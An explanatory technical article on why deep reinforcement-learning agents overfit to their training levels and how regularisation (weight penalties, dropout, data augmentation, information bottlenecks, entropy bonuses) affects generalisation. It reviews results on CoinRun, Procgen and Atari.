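# Regularising deep reinforcement learning against overfitting to its training environments

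## What it means for a reinforcement-learning agent to overfit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward in an environment such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot arm. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. These agents often score very well in the environments they trained in but poorly in new ones of the same sort. This is overfitting, in which a flexible model fits accidental details of its training data along with, or instead of, the underlying pattern. Regularisation is any change to training that aims to prevent overfitting.

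Researchers in other areas of machine learning routinely hold back some data and test the finished model on it, as a basic precaution against overfitting. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted this practice in earnest only around 2018, and they still disagree about why their agents overfit.

### How an agent learns

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a small colour image of the game, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new observation. The episode ends when the agent succeeds, dies or reaches a time limit. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this interaction with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action.

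The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ just below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A small change in γ can greatly change how much a distant reward counts. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) uses 0.999 for a platform game in which a good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the only reward. At that setting, a reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value. At 0.99 it would keep less than 1%, and the agent would have almost no reason to finish a long level.

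A second output of the network, the value function V(s), estimates the return still to come from state s. If an action brings more return than estimated, its advantage A is positive and training should make the action more likely, or less likely if it brings less.

Most of the experiments in this field use one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO alternates between two phases. It runs the current policy in many copies of the environment and records what happens, then makes several passes of gradient ascent over that batch of experience. Reusing a batch is risky, because the policy can drift far from the one that gathered the data. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ = π(a|s) / π′(a|s), where π′ is the policy that gathered the batch, and maximises the batch average of

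min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

With ε = 0.2, there is nothing to gain from pushing a good action beyond 1.2 times its old probability, or a bad one below 0.8 times. Two more terms complete the objective:

L = clipped term − c₁ · (error of V)² + c₂ · H(π)

Here H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the policy. It is zero when one action has probability 1 and largest when all actions are equally likely. The last term is the entropy bonus, which Schulman and colleagues added to keep the agent exploring. Its weight c₂ is small, usually 0.01, in the experiments below. Every quantity in L comes from the training environments, so nothing in L rewards the policy for doing well in other environments.

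### Two objectives and the gap between them

Describing how an agent performs outside its training environments requires a model of a whole family of environments. The usual one is the contextual MDP. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, define it as an MDP whose state consists of a context c, which stays fixed for the whole episode, and a sub-state that changes from step to step. In a generated game, the context is the random seed, and each seed produces one level. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment as another example, with the patient as the context, and *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) treats physical properties such as gravity and friction as the context.

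Write R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π on level c. An agent with N training levels maximises the empirical objective, its average return over those levels:

Ĵ(π) = (1/N) · [ R(π, c₁) + R(π, c₂) + … + R(π, c_N) ]

Its designers care about the population objective, the expected return over every level the generator can produce, each weighted by its probability p(c):

J(π) = Σ p(c) · R(π, c)

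Experimenters cannot run an agent on every possible level, so they estimate J by letting the trained agent play held-out levels without further learning. The generalisation gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out levels. It complements held-out return but cannot replace it, because an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero. This flaw led Keshari (2026) to measure returns against a random floor in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*

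A policy can score high on Ĵ and low on J because it has memorised the training levels. Ghosh and colleagues describe a less obvious cause, using the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. Map-reading is the better strategy in the training zoos, because the robot can learn to read those particular maps without error, so training on Ĵ selects it. If the robot then misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would have worked better. Optimising Ĵ more thoroughly would not help, since map-reading is the best policy on the training zoos. The robot has no estimate of how uncertain it should be about a map it has not seen.

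### Why the problem stayed hidden

For years the standard benchmarks could not reveal a gap between training and test performance, because they had no held-out levels. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers using the Atari video games and the MuJoCo robot simulations evaluated a policy in the same environment they had trained it in. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls evaluation by training return the "standard practice" of the time. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's plain-language account of its experiments, likens this to testing on the training set in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers.

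Agents were tested in their training environments partly because reinforcement learning developed around agents that go on learning in one environment, and its formal set-up has no separate test stage. If the goal is to master one game, then that game is a fair test. But the simulators also made memorisation easy. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a simulator is a finite, deterministic program whose only source of noise is its random seed, so an agent that practises long enough on a fixed seed will encounter all the noise. Weight penalties and dropout also remained rare in deep reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this was because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same.

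Researchers did worry about one narrow form of memorisation. In the original Atari emulator, the same sequence of button presses always produced the same game. An algorithm known as Brute exploited this by searching for a good sequence and replaying it without using the screen images. In 2015 Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed sticky actions as a remedy. At every step, there is some chance that the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one, which makes Brute's fixed sequences fail. In 2017 nobody had checked whether the same noise would also expose a neural network that had memorised its levels.

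### The experiments of 2018

Two studies tested for overfitting by splitting levels into training and held-out sets. One of them, *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018), trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 small grid mazes, where they had to collect objects with positive reward and avoid objects with negative reward. The best possible score was 2.1 in every maze. During training, an extra copy of the network played held-out mazes without learning from them. On the simplest mazes, the best agents with convolutional networks (the standard kind for images) all scored 2.1 on their training mazes, but their held-out scores were −0.1 with 10 training mazes, 1.2 with 100, 2.0 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 10,000.

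They then tested how much such a network can memorise. In the training mazes, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, using the maze's seed so that the flips were the same every time an agent played that maze. What an agent learns about the rewards in one maze is useless in the next, so it can only get a high training score by memorising. The agents still had training scores of 2.1 on 100 of these mazes and 2.0 on 1,000. With 10,000, the training score fell to 1.2, still far above random play. Scores on held-out mazes were below zero throughout.

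Sticky actions did little to prevent this overfitting. Agents trained with a 25% chance of repeating an action, or from random starting squares, did slightly better on held-out mazes but could still fit scrambled mazes almost perfectly. Sticky actions also failed to reveal overfitting. Agents that had overfitted to ten mazes kept their high scores when the experimenters replayed those mazes with sticky actions, because a repeated move displaces the agent only a little and the network recovers. Only testing on separate levels distinguished the overfitted agents from the others.

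Zhang, Ballas and Pineau studied continuous control, where actions are forces or torques. They trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. An arm that reaches for a point generalised well. An arm that throws a ball into a box generalised poorly from very few seeds, but five worked almost as well as a hundred: its average return on test seeds was about −101 after training on one seed, −53 after five and −50 after a hundred (closer to zero is better). When the task had five randomly placed boxes and the arm was told which one to hit, the agent overfitted even with 100 seeds. In another task, built on photographs and handwritten digits, the agent uncovers an image patch by patch and names what it shows. There, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 10,000 training images of digits.

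They drew the fairly mild conclusion that a modest variety of training seeds is enough in simple simulators. The throwing task suggests that this is unsafe to rely on, because adding a single variable raised the number of seeds required from about five to more than a hundred.

Later work raises the same concern about older benchmarks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) presents HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games. Most variations make the game easier, so a human player's score should stay the same or rise, and a drop in an agent's score suggests that it learned a shortcut. However, Atari-100K, a popular test of how fast agents learn, still uses identical game layouts for training and evaluation, according to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value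 Dynamics* (2026).

### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun to test whether the result from tiny grid mazes would carry over to something more like a video game. The player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, past pits, saws and moving enemies. Any collision is fatal. The coin is the only reward, and an episode ends when the player reaches it, dies or has taken 1,000 steps. Each seed generates one level, with a difficulty from 1 to 3. The designers kept the game simple enough for existing algorithms to learn a near-optimal policy given enough levels.

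They trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth trained on a new level in every episode. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets and scored every final agent over 10,000 episodes. The scores below are the percentages of levels solved by agents using Nature-CNN, a small three-layer convolutional network.

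| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 4.92 |
| 12,000 | 89.11 | 86.41 | 2.70 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 |

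With 500 training levels, the agent fails on about 2% of those levels and about 29% of held-out levels. Five hundred levels is a lot for a game a person could learn in minutes. Repetition explains part of the gap. OpenAI says the ninth agent played roughly two million levels, once each. Over the same number of episodes, an agent with 500 levels would play each one about 4,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels would play each one about 125 times.

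Increasing the number of training levels from 500 to 16,000 shrinks the gap between training and held-out performance by 25.65 points. Better play on held-out levels accounts for 17.04 of those points, and worse play on training levels accounts for the other 8.61. About a third of the reduction is therefore of no benefit to someone who wants a capable agent.

The agent in the bottom row never meets the same level twice, so it cannot overfit to particular levels, and its gap of 0.83 shows roughly what chance produces in this experiment. Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting at 16,000 levels as still noticeable, but the gap there is 1.66 points, which makes it a borderline case. The overfitting is clear for agents trained on up to 4,000 levels.

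The number of training levels needed to avoid overfitting depends on the game and the network. A larger network, IMPALA-CNN, solved 80.25% of held-out levels after training on the same 500 levels. In a companion game of random mazes, the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. There, IMPALA-CNN with an added memory trained on 16,000 mazes and solved 99.19% of them, but only 87.49% of held-out mazes. The gap vanished only at around 128,000 training mazes.

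### Procgen

CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, a suite that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released with *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) so that conclusions would not rest on one game. The games range from mazes to shooters, and all use the same image size and 15 actions. In hard mode, the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. Easy mode needs about an eighth of the computing power and trains the agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps. Both modes test the agent on the full range of levels. To average over games with different scoring, the suite rescales each return R as (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin), where Rmin and Rmax are fixed for each game.

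PPO agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, training return also rose once the number of levels passed a certain point, the reverse of the usual pattern in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large training set acts as an implicit curriculum, because it contains levels of many difficulties and skills learned on one level help with another.

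In one of their experiments, which bears directly on earlier research on Atari games, they trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Completing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode, much as in an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training curves looked like steady progress. When the experimenters shuffled the sequence, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general, which the training curves alone would have given a reader no reason to suspect.

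The easy-mode protocol is still in use. Keshari's 2026 experiments and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* both train on 200 levels. Keshari calls the gap the field's "headline transfer metric".

### Five diagnoses

Few researchers now dispute that the generalisation gap exists, but they disagree about its cause and therefore about how to reduce it. One explanation is ordinary overfitting, in which a large network fits the accidental features of too few levels. This suggests the methods used in image classification: weight penalties, dropout and altered copies of the observations. Another is that the policy becomes too certain and has no alternative to try when it misreads a new level, in which case training should keep its actions random through a larger entropy bonus or added noise. A third is limited experience. An agent that has found one good route through a level knows little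 about the rest of it, so it should explore more of the training levels. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) counts incomplete exploration among the root limits on generalisation. Other researchers blame the network's architecture, which makes some regularities easy to learn and others hard, and would change or enlarge the encoder. The last explanation is the order of training, because what a network learns early can help or hamper what it learns later. This suggests training in stages or distilling the agent into a fresh network.

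## Treating it as ordinary overfitting with weight penalties, dropout and augmentation

Much of the evidence fits the view that these agents overfit just as image classifiers do. They use the same convolutional networks, they can memorise a thousand mazes with scrambled rewards, and their generalisation gap closes as training levels are added. When a supervised model overfits, its test score typically rises and then falls while its training score keeps improving. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, found the same pattern in an Atari game.

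### What each remedy does to a policy network

An L2 penalty, also called weight decay, adds (λ/2)·‖θ‖² to the training loss, where θ stands for all the weights of the network. With learning rate α, a gradient step on the loss L becomes

θ ← (1 − αλ)θ − α∇L(θ)

A weight penalty shrinks every weight slightly at each training step unless the gradient from the training data offsets it. A network with small weights tends to change its output gradually as its input changes, so similar screens get similar action probabilities, and one odd background tile is less likely to change the action.

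Dropout sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability p on every training pass. The network cannot base a decision on a few units that recognise one particular level, because any of them may be missing. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations by their mean and variance over the current batch of observations. It regularises by adding noise, since the activations for a given screen vary slightly with the rest of the batch. Both methods therefore make the policy vary randomly during training.

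Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its observations, such as cropped, recoloured or partly masked screens, so that it stops relying on details that the alterations destroy. Early stopping ends training before the network can fit the small, incidental details of its training levels, without changing the objective.

### Tests on CoinRun and Atari

In 2019 Cobbe and colleagues tried four of these remedies on CoinRun, with IMPALA-CNN agents and 500 training levels. They varied the L2 weight from 0 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the dropout probability from 0 to 0.25, and got the best results at 10⁻⁴ and 0.1. Both methods narrowed the generalisation gap. Dropout narrowed it less, and its agents converged slowly, so they needed 512 million training steps instead of 256 million. For augmentation, the experimenters covered several rectangles of each screen with random colours. This raised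 the held-out score, as did batch normalisation after every convolutional layer. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of the four remedies.

Farebrother and colleagues (2018) set a harder test. All CoinRun levels come from one generator, but many Atari cartridges contain several versions of a game, designed to entertain people rather than to test algorithms. They trained DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that estimates the return of each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training lasted 50 million frames on the default version of four games, and they then ran DQN on nine other versions without further learning. They did this both without regularisation and with an L2 weight of 10⁻⁴ and light dropout (5% in the convolutional layers, 10% in the layer after them). The table gives the average scores and, for comparison, the scores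 from repeating the single best action throughout and from training an agent on the new version from scratch.

| New version of the game | Not regularised | Regularised | One action repeated | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, buses and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, the same with harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 7.5 | 29.9 |
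| HERO, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 75.8 | 1,425.2 |
| HERO, starting at level 10 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 326.1 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 192.6 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and a wider ship | 140.4 | 146.0 | 180.9 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179.0 | 290.0 | 174.6 | 518.0 |

In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, scores on the two versions with buses rose and then fell as training on the default version went on. With regularisation, they kept rising for most of the training. The other three games showed no such clear rise and fall.

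Regularisation raised the score in seven of the nine versions, but several of these gains are weaker than they look. In the two Freeway versions with buses, the regularised agent did barely better than a chicken that ignores the traffic and walks straight ahead, and it may have learned little more than to do the same. Farebrother and colleagues noticed that heavier dropout made scores go flat, and suggested that the network had come to favour one action whatever was on the screen. The larger gains in Space Invaders varied greatly between the five runs. The most convincing result is the Freeway version with changing speeds, where the gain of 4.8 points was several times the spread between runs and the agent scored far more than it would have by repeating any single action.

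The regularised agents also did worse on the default version. After 50 million frames they scored 25.9 instead of 31.4 in Freeway, and 34.1 instead of 72.5 in Breakout.

The benefit was larger when the agents could keep learning. After another 50 million frames on the level-5 version of HERO, agents that started from regularised weights averaged about 4,105, compared with 497 from unregularised weights and 1,425 from random ones. Farebrother and colleagues concluded that the main benefit of regularisation is that it produces features that adapt well to a related task. These results are good evidence that regularisation changes what a network learns, but an agent facing a held-out level gets no chance to adapt.

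### When to stop training

The Freeway curves also show that early stopping can help but is hard to apply. Ending training at the peak would have helped on the versions with buses. On the version with changing speeds, however, the score levelled off and did not fall, so the best time to stop depends on the level the agent will meet. A designer can find that time only by testing on levels outside the training set, and any level used this way no longer counts as unseen.

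*Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Ada, Ugur and Akin, 2019) used early stopping when the physics of the new task differed more strongly from those of the training task. It combined early stopping with a stricter form of PPO's clipping, which discards the samples that Ada, Ugur and Akin believed caused overfitting. They compared this combination with RARL, which trains an agent against a disruptive opponent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of early stopping.

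### Noise that spoils the agent's own data

The analogy with image classification begins to fail because an agent gathers its own data, whereas a classifier's training images stay the same however badly it performs. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, identified three ways in which noise inside the network does harm. It can trigger a bad action that ends the episode, so the agent never sees the rest of the level. It makes the value function and the advantages computed from it unstable. It also disturbs PPO's ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action. With dropout, the two probabilities may be computed with different units missing, so the ratio can differ from 1 even when no weight has changed.

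Their remedy, selective noise injection, switches the noise off wherever it has no regularising purpose. The agent collects its experience and estimates values without noise. It then updates the policy with a mixture of two gradients:

λ · (gradient without noise) + (1 − λ) · (gradient with noise)

Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the L2 weight. The noiseless part keeps the ratio steady, and the noisy part regularises. For dropout, "without noise" means keeping the same units dropped while the agent collects a batch and learns from it.

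Igl and colleagues also proposed a regulariser of their own, the information bottleneck actor-critic (IBAC). Its encoder turns a screen s into a probability distribution over features z, and the policy sees only a sample from it. The loss gains a term

β · KL( p(z|s) ‖ N(0, I) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution lies from a standard bell curve that is the same for every screen. Passing on any detail of the screen therefore has a cost, and the network should keep only details that earn their cost in return. Igl and colleagues expected this to matter most early in training, when the agent has seen little beyond the starting area and accidental correlations are common.

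They tested the combination, IBAC-SNI, in 2019 on a grid world with a new random layout in every episode. It solved 43% of the two-room layouts, where the other agents solved under 3%, and 21% of the three-room layouts, where the others solved none. On CoinRun, again with 500 training levels, they gave every agent an L2 penalty and augmentation. Adding IBAC-SNI improved the held-out score further, but adding dropout or batch normalisation lowered it. Batch normalisation did worst, although Cobbe and colleagues' best agent had used it. Without the L2 penalty and augmentation, IBAC learned faster, but the bottleneck alone did not prevent overfitting, and the held-out score eventually declined with further training.

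Later results for the bottleneck were mixed. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports gains from raising β gradually, so that the policy always has usable features while the encoder compresses more and more. In CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the resulting policy still worked with physical parameters more than ten times larger than those in training. On images, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) found in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that IBAC-SNI's mean held-out return across all 16 Procgen games was only 3% above that of PPO, and its median was 14% below.

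### Why altered screens bias the policy gradient

Raileanu and colleagues focused mainly on augmentation, which has a related flaw. The simplest approach, RAD (reinforcement learning with augmented data), alters the screens in PPO's batch and trains on them as if the agent had seen them. If f(s) is the altered screen, PPO's ratio becomes π(a|f(s)) / π′(a|s). Before the first update on a batch, the new policy π and the old policy π′ are identical, so the ratio should equal 1, but altering the screen can change it. Suppose the agent gives "jump" a probability of 0.5 on the original screen and 0.8 on a recoloured copy. The ratio is 1.6 before the agent has learned anything, and if the jump was a good action, clipping at 1.2 removes its gradient. Using the altered screen in both the numerator and the denominator does not solve the problem, because the agent chose its action by looking at the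 original.

Their algorithm, data-regularised actor-critic (DrAC), leaves PPO's objective on the original screens and uses the altered ones only in two consistency terms:

G_π = KL( π(a|s) ‖ π(a|f(s)) )

G_V = ( V(s) − V(f(s)) )²

J_DrAC = J_PPO − 0.1 · (G_π + G_V)

The penalties train the network to give an altered screen the same action probabilities and value as the original. The predictions for the original serve as fixed targets, so the penalties do not shift them towards the predictions for the altered screen.

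In a study first published in 2020, Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, with ten runs per method. The table shows the mean returns as percentages of PPO's return on the same kind of level.

| Method | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| RAD, best augmentation for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 |
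| DrAC, best augmentation for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| DrAC, cropping in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| DrAC, augmentation chosen automatically | 118.9 | 139.7 |

Most of the improvement on held-out levels came from augmentation itself. The consistency terms added about 7 points to a gain of 31, a difference within the spread between runs. They mattered much more when the augmentation was severe. With greyscale images or randomly filtered colours, RAD did far worse than plain PPO in three games, while DrAC matched or beat PPO.

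The rows marked "best augmentation" overstate the performance of both methods, because the experimenters picked the best augmentation for each game using held-out levels. The automatic version reached 139.7 without doing this. It kept a running average of the returns that followed each augmentation during training and favoured the ones that did well. The augmentation needs to be chosen for each game because cropping worked best in about half of them and changes of colour in most of the others, and games that look alike often needed different augmentations. Flipping a game screen also swaps the meaning of left and right, which is not a problem when flipping a photograph of a cat.

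Another measurement supports the proposed mechanism. When the experimenters replaced a level's background with one from another game, the automatic DrAC agent's action probabilities changed less than the PPO agent's (an average divergence of 0.16 against 0.25). The overfitting view predicts this lower sensitivity to irrelevant scenery. But advocates of wider exploration use a hidden maze to argue that ignoring irrelevant detail is not enough.

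### Higher returns without any new levels

DrAC also raised the return on training levels by almost a fifth. Ordinary regularisation should leave training performance unchanged or slightly worse, so some of these methods may simply help the agent learn.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) give the clearest evidence of this in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*. They applied six regularisers to four algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks (36 algorithm-task pairs) and tested every agent in its training environment. A regulariser counted as an improvement if its average return over five runs, minus one standard deviation, exceeded both the average without regularisation and a minimum level of competence. By this standard, the L2 penalty improved 52.8% of the pairs and the entropy bonus 44.4%.

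That is 19 pairs against 16, but which method helps more often depends on the algorithm. With PPO, the L2 penalty helped in 66.7% of tasks and the entropy bonus in 22.2%. With A2C, an older policy-gradient algorithm, the L2 penalty helped in 33.3% and the entropy bonus in 77.8%. Neither method clearly did harm in any pair.

In the most striking case, PPO on a simulated humanoid achieved a return of 3,485 without regularisation, 3,805 with an entropy bonus and 8,148 with an L2 penalty. Both regularisers made the policy much more random, but only the L2 penalty shrank the weights, from a total norm of about 31 to about 9. Liu and colleagues inferred that greater randomness cannot fully explain the improvement and suggested that small weights make the network easier to optimise.

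These experiments had no held-out environments, so they are evidence about optimisation and cannot show a smaller generalisation gap. Liu and colleagues argue, correctly, that an agent must still generalise from the situations it has met to others in the same environment, but this is much less demanding than playing a new level. The results also create a difficulty for the overfitting view, because a regulariser can raise held-out return just by producing a better-trained agent.

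The study does support what Igl and colleagues said about noise. Dropout clearly lowered returns in 44.4% of cases and batch normalisation in 66.7%, almost always with algorithms that learn only from fresh experience. But both methods often helped SAC, which learns from a large store of old experience and so does not need the policy that gathered the data to match the one it is updating. TRPO rejects any update that changes the policy too much, and with dropout it made no updates.

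Regularising only the policy network worked best. On six of the tasks, an L2 penalty improved 58.3% of the pairs when applied to the policy network, 16.7% when applied to the value network and 37.5% when applied to both.

### Newer regularisers

Two methods from 2026 try to say more exactly what a regulariser should suppress. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, penalise complexity in the function a network computes and ignore the size of its weights. They take two observations, x₁ and x₂, and feed the network a series of blends, αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, as α runs from 0 to 1. They then fit a polynomial to the outputs along this path. If the output changes steadily, a polynomial of low degree fits it, while an output that swings back and forth needs high-degree terms. The "effective degree" adds up the sizes of the fitted coefficients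 c_k, each multiplied by its degree k:

ED = Σ k · |c_k|

The average over many pairs becomes a penalty in the training loss. In tests on image classifiers, effective degree tracked the generalisation gap better than several older measures. For one standard network, the gap even tended to be larger when the total size of the weights was smaller. This counts against the simple explanation that the L2 penalty works because small weights mean a simple function.

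Zhang and colleagues then added the penalty to PPO's policy network in four Procgen games, with 500 hard-mode training levels and three runs each. Final held-out return was higher in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and the agent learned faster in Jumper. The result extends the classifier analogy to a new kind of penalty, but the evidence is thin because they tested only four of the 16 games and compared the method only with plain PPO. They also warn that the penalty can backfire when the simplest feature is misleading.

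Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, add noise in carefully chosen directions. They trained an agent in a simple platform game, then changed only the game's appearance (the background, the look of the player, or the number of distracting figures) and recorded how the encoder's features shifted. The features shifted mostly along directions in which they already varied during training. In each of the three tests, the ten directions with the greatest variation during training accounted for 85% to 96% of the shift in the average features.

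Their method adds noise along those directions while the agent trains:

ẑ = z + Σ pᵢ σᵢ εᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is one of the main directions, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the features along it, εᵢ is a random draw from a normal distribution and pᵢ sets the strength of the noise. In the platform game, performance peaked when the maximum strength was about 0.9. The agent did worse with equal noise in every direction than with no noise, so a regulariser's success can depend on the direction of the noise as well as its amount.

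In each of five Procgen games, the method had a higher final return and a smaller generalisation gap than plain PPO. Results against eight other methods were more even. It was clearly best in Bigfish, but CTRL was best in Heist, and RAD also reached high returns in Jumper. Zelezetsky and colleagues tuned the strength and timing of the noise for each game, an advantage that plain PPO did not have.

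The method is meant for games whose appearance changes while the rules and physics stay the same. Inverting all the colours on the screen moved the features in directions that had hardly varied during training, and much of the method's advantage disappeared.

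## Keeping the policy random with entropy bonuses and action noise

Some researchers attribute the generalisation gap to the policy becoming too certain during training. It ends up putting nearly all its probability on one action in each situation, so if that action is wrong on a new level, the agent keeps repeating it.

### Three ways to add randomness

PPO's entropy bonus adds k_H · H(π) to the training objective. The policy's entropy, H(π), can be at most ln 15 (about 2.71) with Procgen's 15 actions, and the weight k_H is another name for c₂ in PPO's original formula. The effect of this weight is easiest to see in a one-step choice between two actions, worth 1 and 0. If the agent takes the better action with probability p, it maximises

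p + k_H · [ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ]

The derivative is zero when ln( p / (1 − p) ) = 1/k_H, so the best choice is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/k_H))

At a weight of 1, the agent picks the better action with probability 0.73 and gives up 27% of the reward. The probability is 0.88 at a weight of 0.5 and almost 1 at 0.1. If the actions were worth 0.1 and 0 instead, the probability at a weight of 0.1 would again be 0.73, because it depends only on the ratio of the value difference to the weight. A small bonus therefore affects the policy much more where the actions are about equally good than where one is clearly better.

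Maximum-entropy RL goes further and puts the entropy into the reward itself. The agent maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · ( rₜ + α · H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

PPO's entropy bonus makes the policy more random in each situation the agent has visited, but doesn't reward the agent for reaching situations where it can act randomly later. Maximum-entropy RL does, so it can change where the agent goes as well as how it acts there. In *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, Choe and Kim describe PPO's bonus as a heuristic and maximum-entropy RL as better grounded in theory, but with a biased objective. The best-known maximum-entropy algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC).

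At every step, epsilon-greedy noise replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one with probability ε, leaving the objective unchanged. This probability is the same everywhere, so the agent cannot learn to switch the noise off at the edge of a pit. With an entropy bonus, the network can learn to be nearly certain there and random on open ground.

### Why a random agent might cope better

Random actions, like sticky actions, make it useless to memorise a sequence of moves. A good CoinRun player needs at least 50 steps to finish a level. With ε = 0.05, the agent gets through 50 steps without an override only about 8% of the time, so it has to learn to respond to the screen. But it can still memorise the right response at each point of each training level, as agents with sticky actions did in the 2018 maze experiments.

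Noise also pushes the agent off its usual route, so it sees more of each level and practises recovering from mistakes. The effect is probably modest, because independent random moves often cancel out and leave the agent close to where it would have been without them.

A stronger argument for randomness is that it can stop an agent from repeating the same mistake on a level it does not understand. In 2021 Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. It could keep guessing until it was right, but lost one point for each wrong guess. The best policy on the training pictures is deterministic, since the agent can learn all the answers. On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or kept giving the same wrong answer. Two variants with the same training performance did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a wrong first answer,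 and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

To try the labels one by one, an agent must remember its earlier guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that without this memory, the best policy picks each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. Suppose one label is 90% likely to be correct and another 10%. The agent should then guess them 75% and 25% of the time, and will need 1.6 guesses on average. An agent that always guesses the more likely label will never finish in the 10% of cases where the other label is correct. An agent without memory should therefore respond to epistemic uncertainty by acting somewhat randomly, however well it was trained, and the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain it is.

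### Easier optimisation

Entropy may also help by making training easier. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. They calculated the gradient exactly, which removed sampling noise, yet about 25% of random starting points still led to the poorer reward. When they added an entropy term and reduced it during training, none did.

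They then found that the objective was almost flat around the poorer solution, where small changes to the weights in random directions brought no improvement. A valley of bad policies separated this solution from the better one. With the entropy term, changes in many directions increased the objective, and a smooth path connected the two solutions.

In simulated robot tasks, Ahmed and colleagues controlled randomness through σ, the standard deviation of the agent's actions. On Hopper and Walker, two walking robots, agents trained with more noise earned 2 to 8 times the final reward of agents trained at σ = 0.1. The best learning rate was ten times higher at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. On a third robot, HalfCheetah, all noise levels led to similar final rewards.

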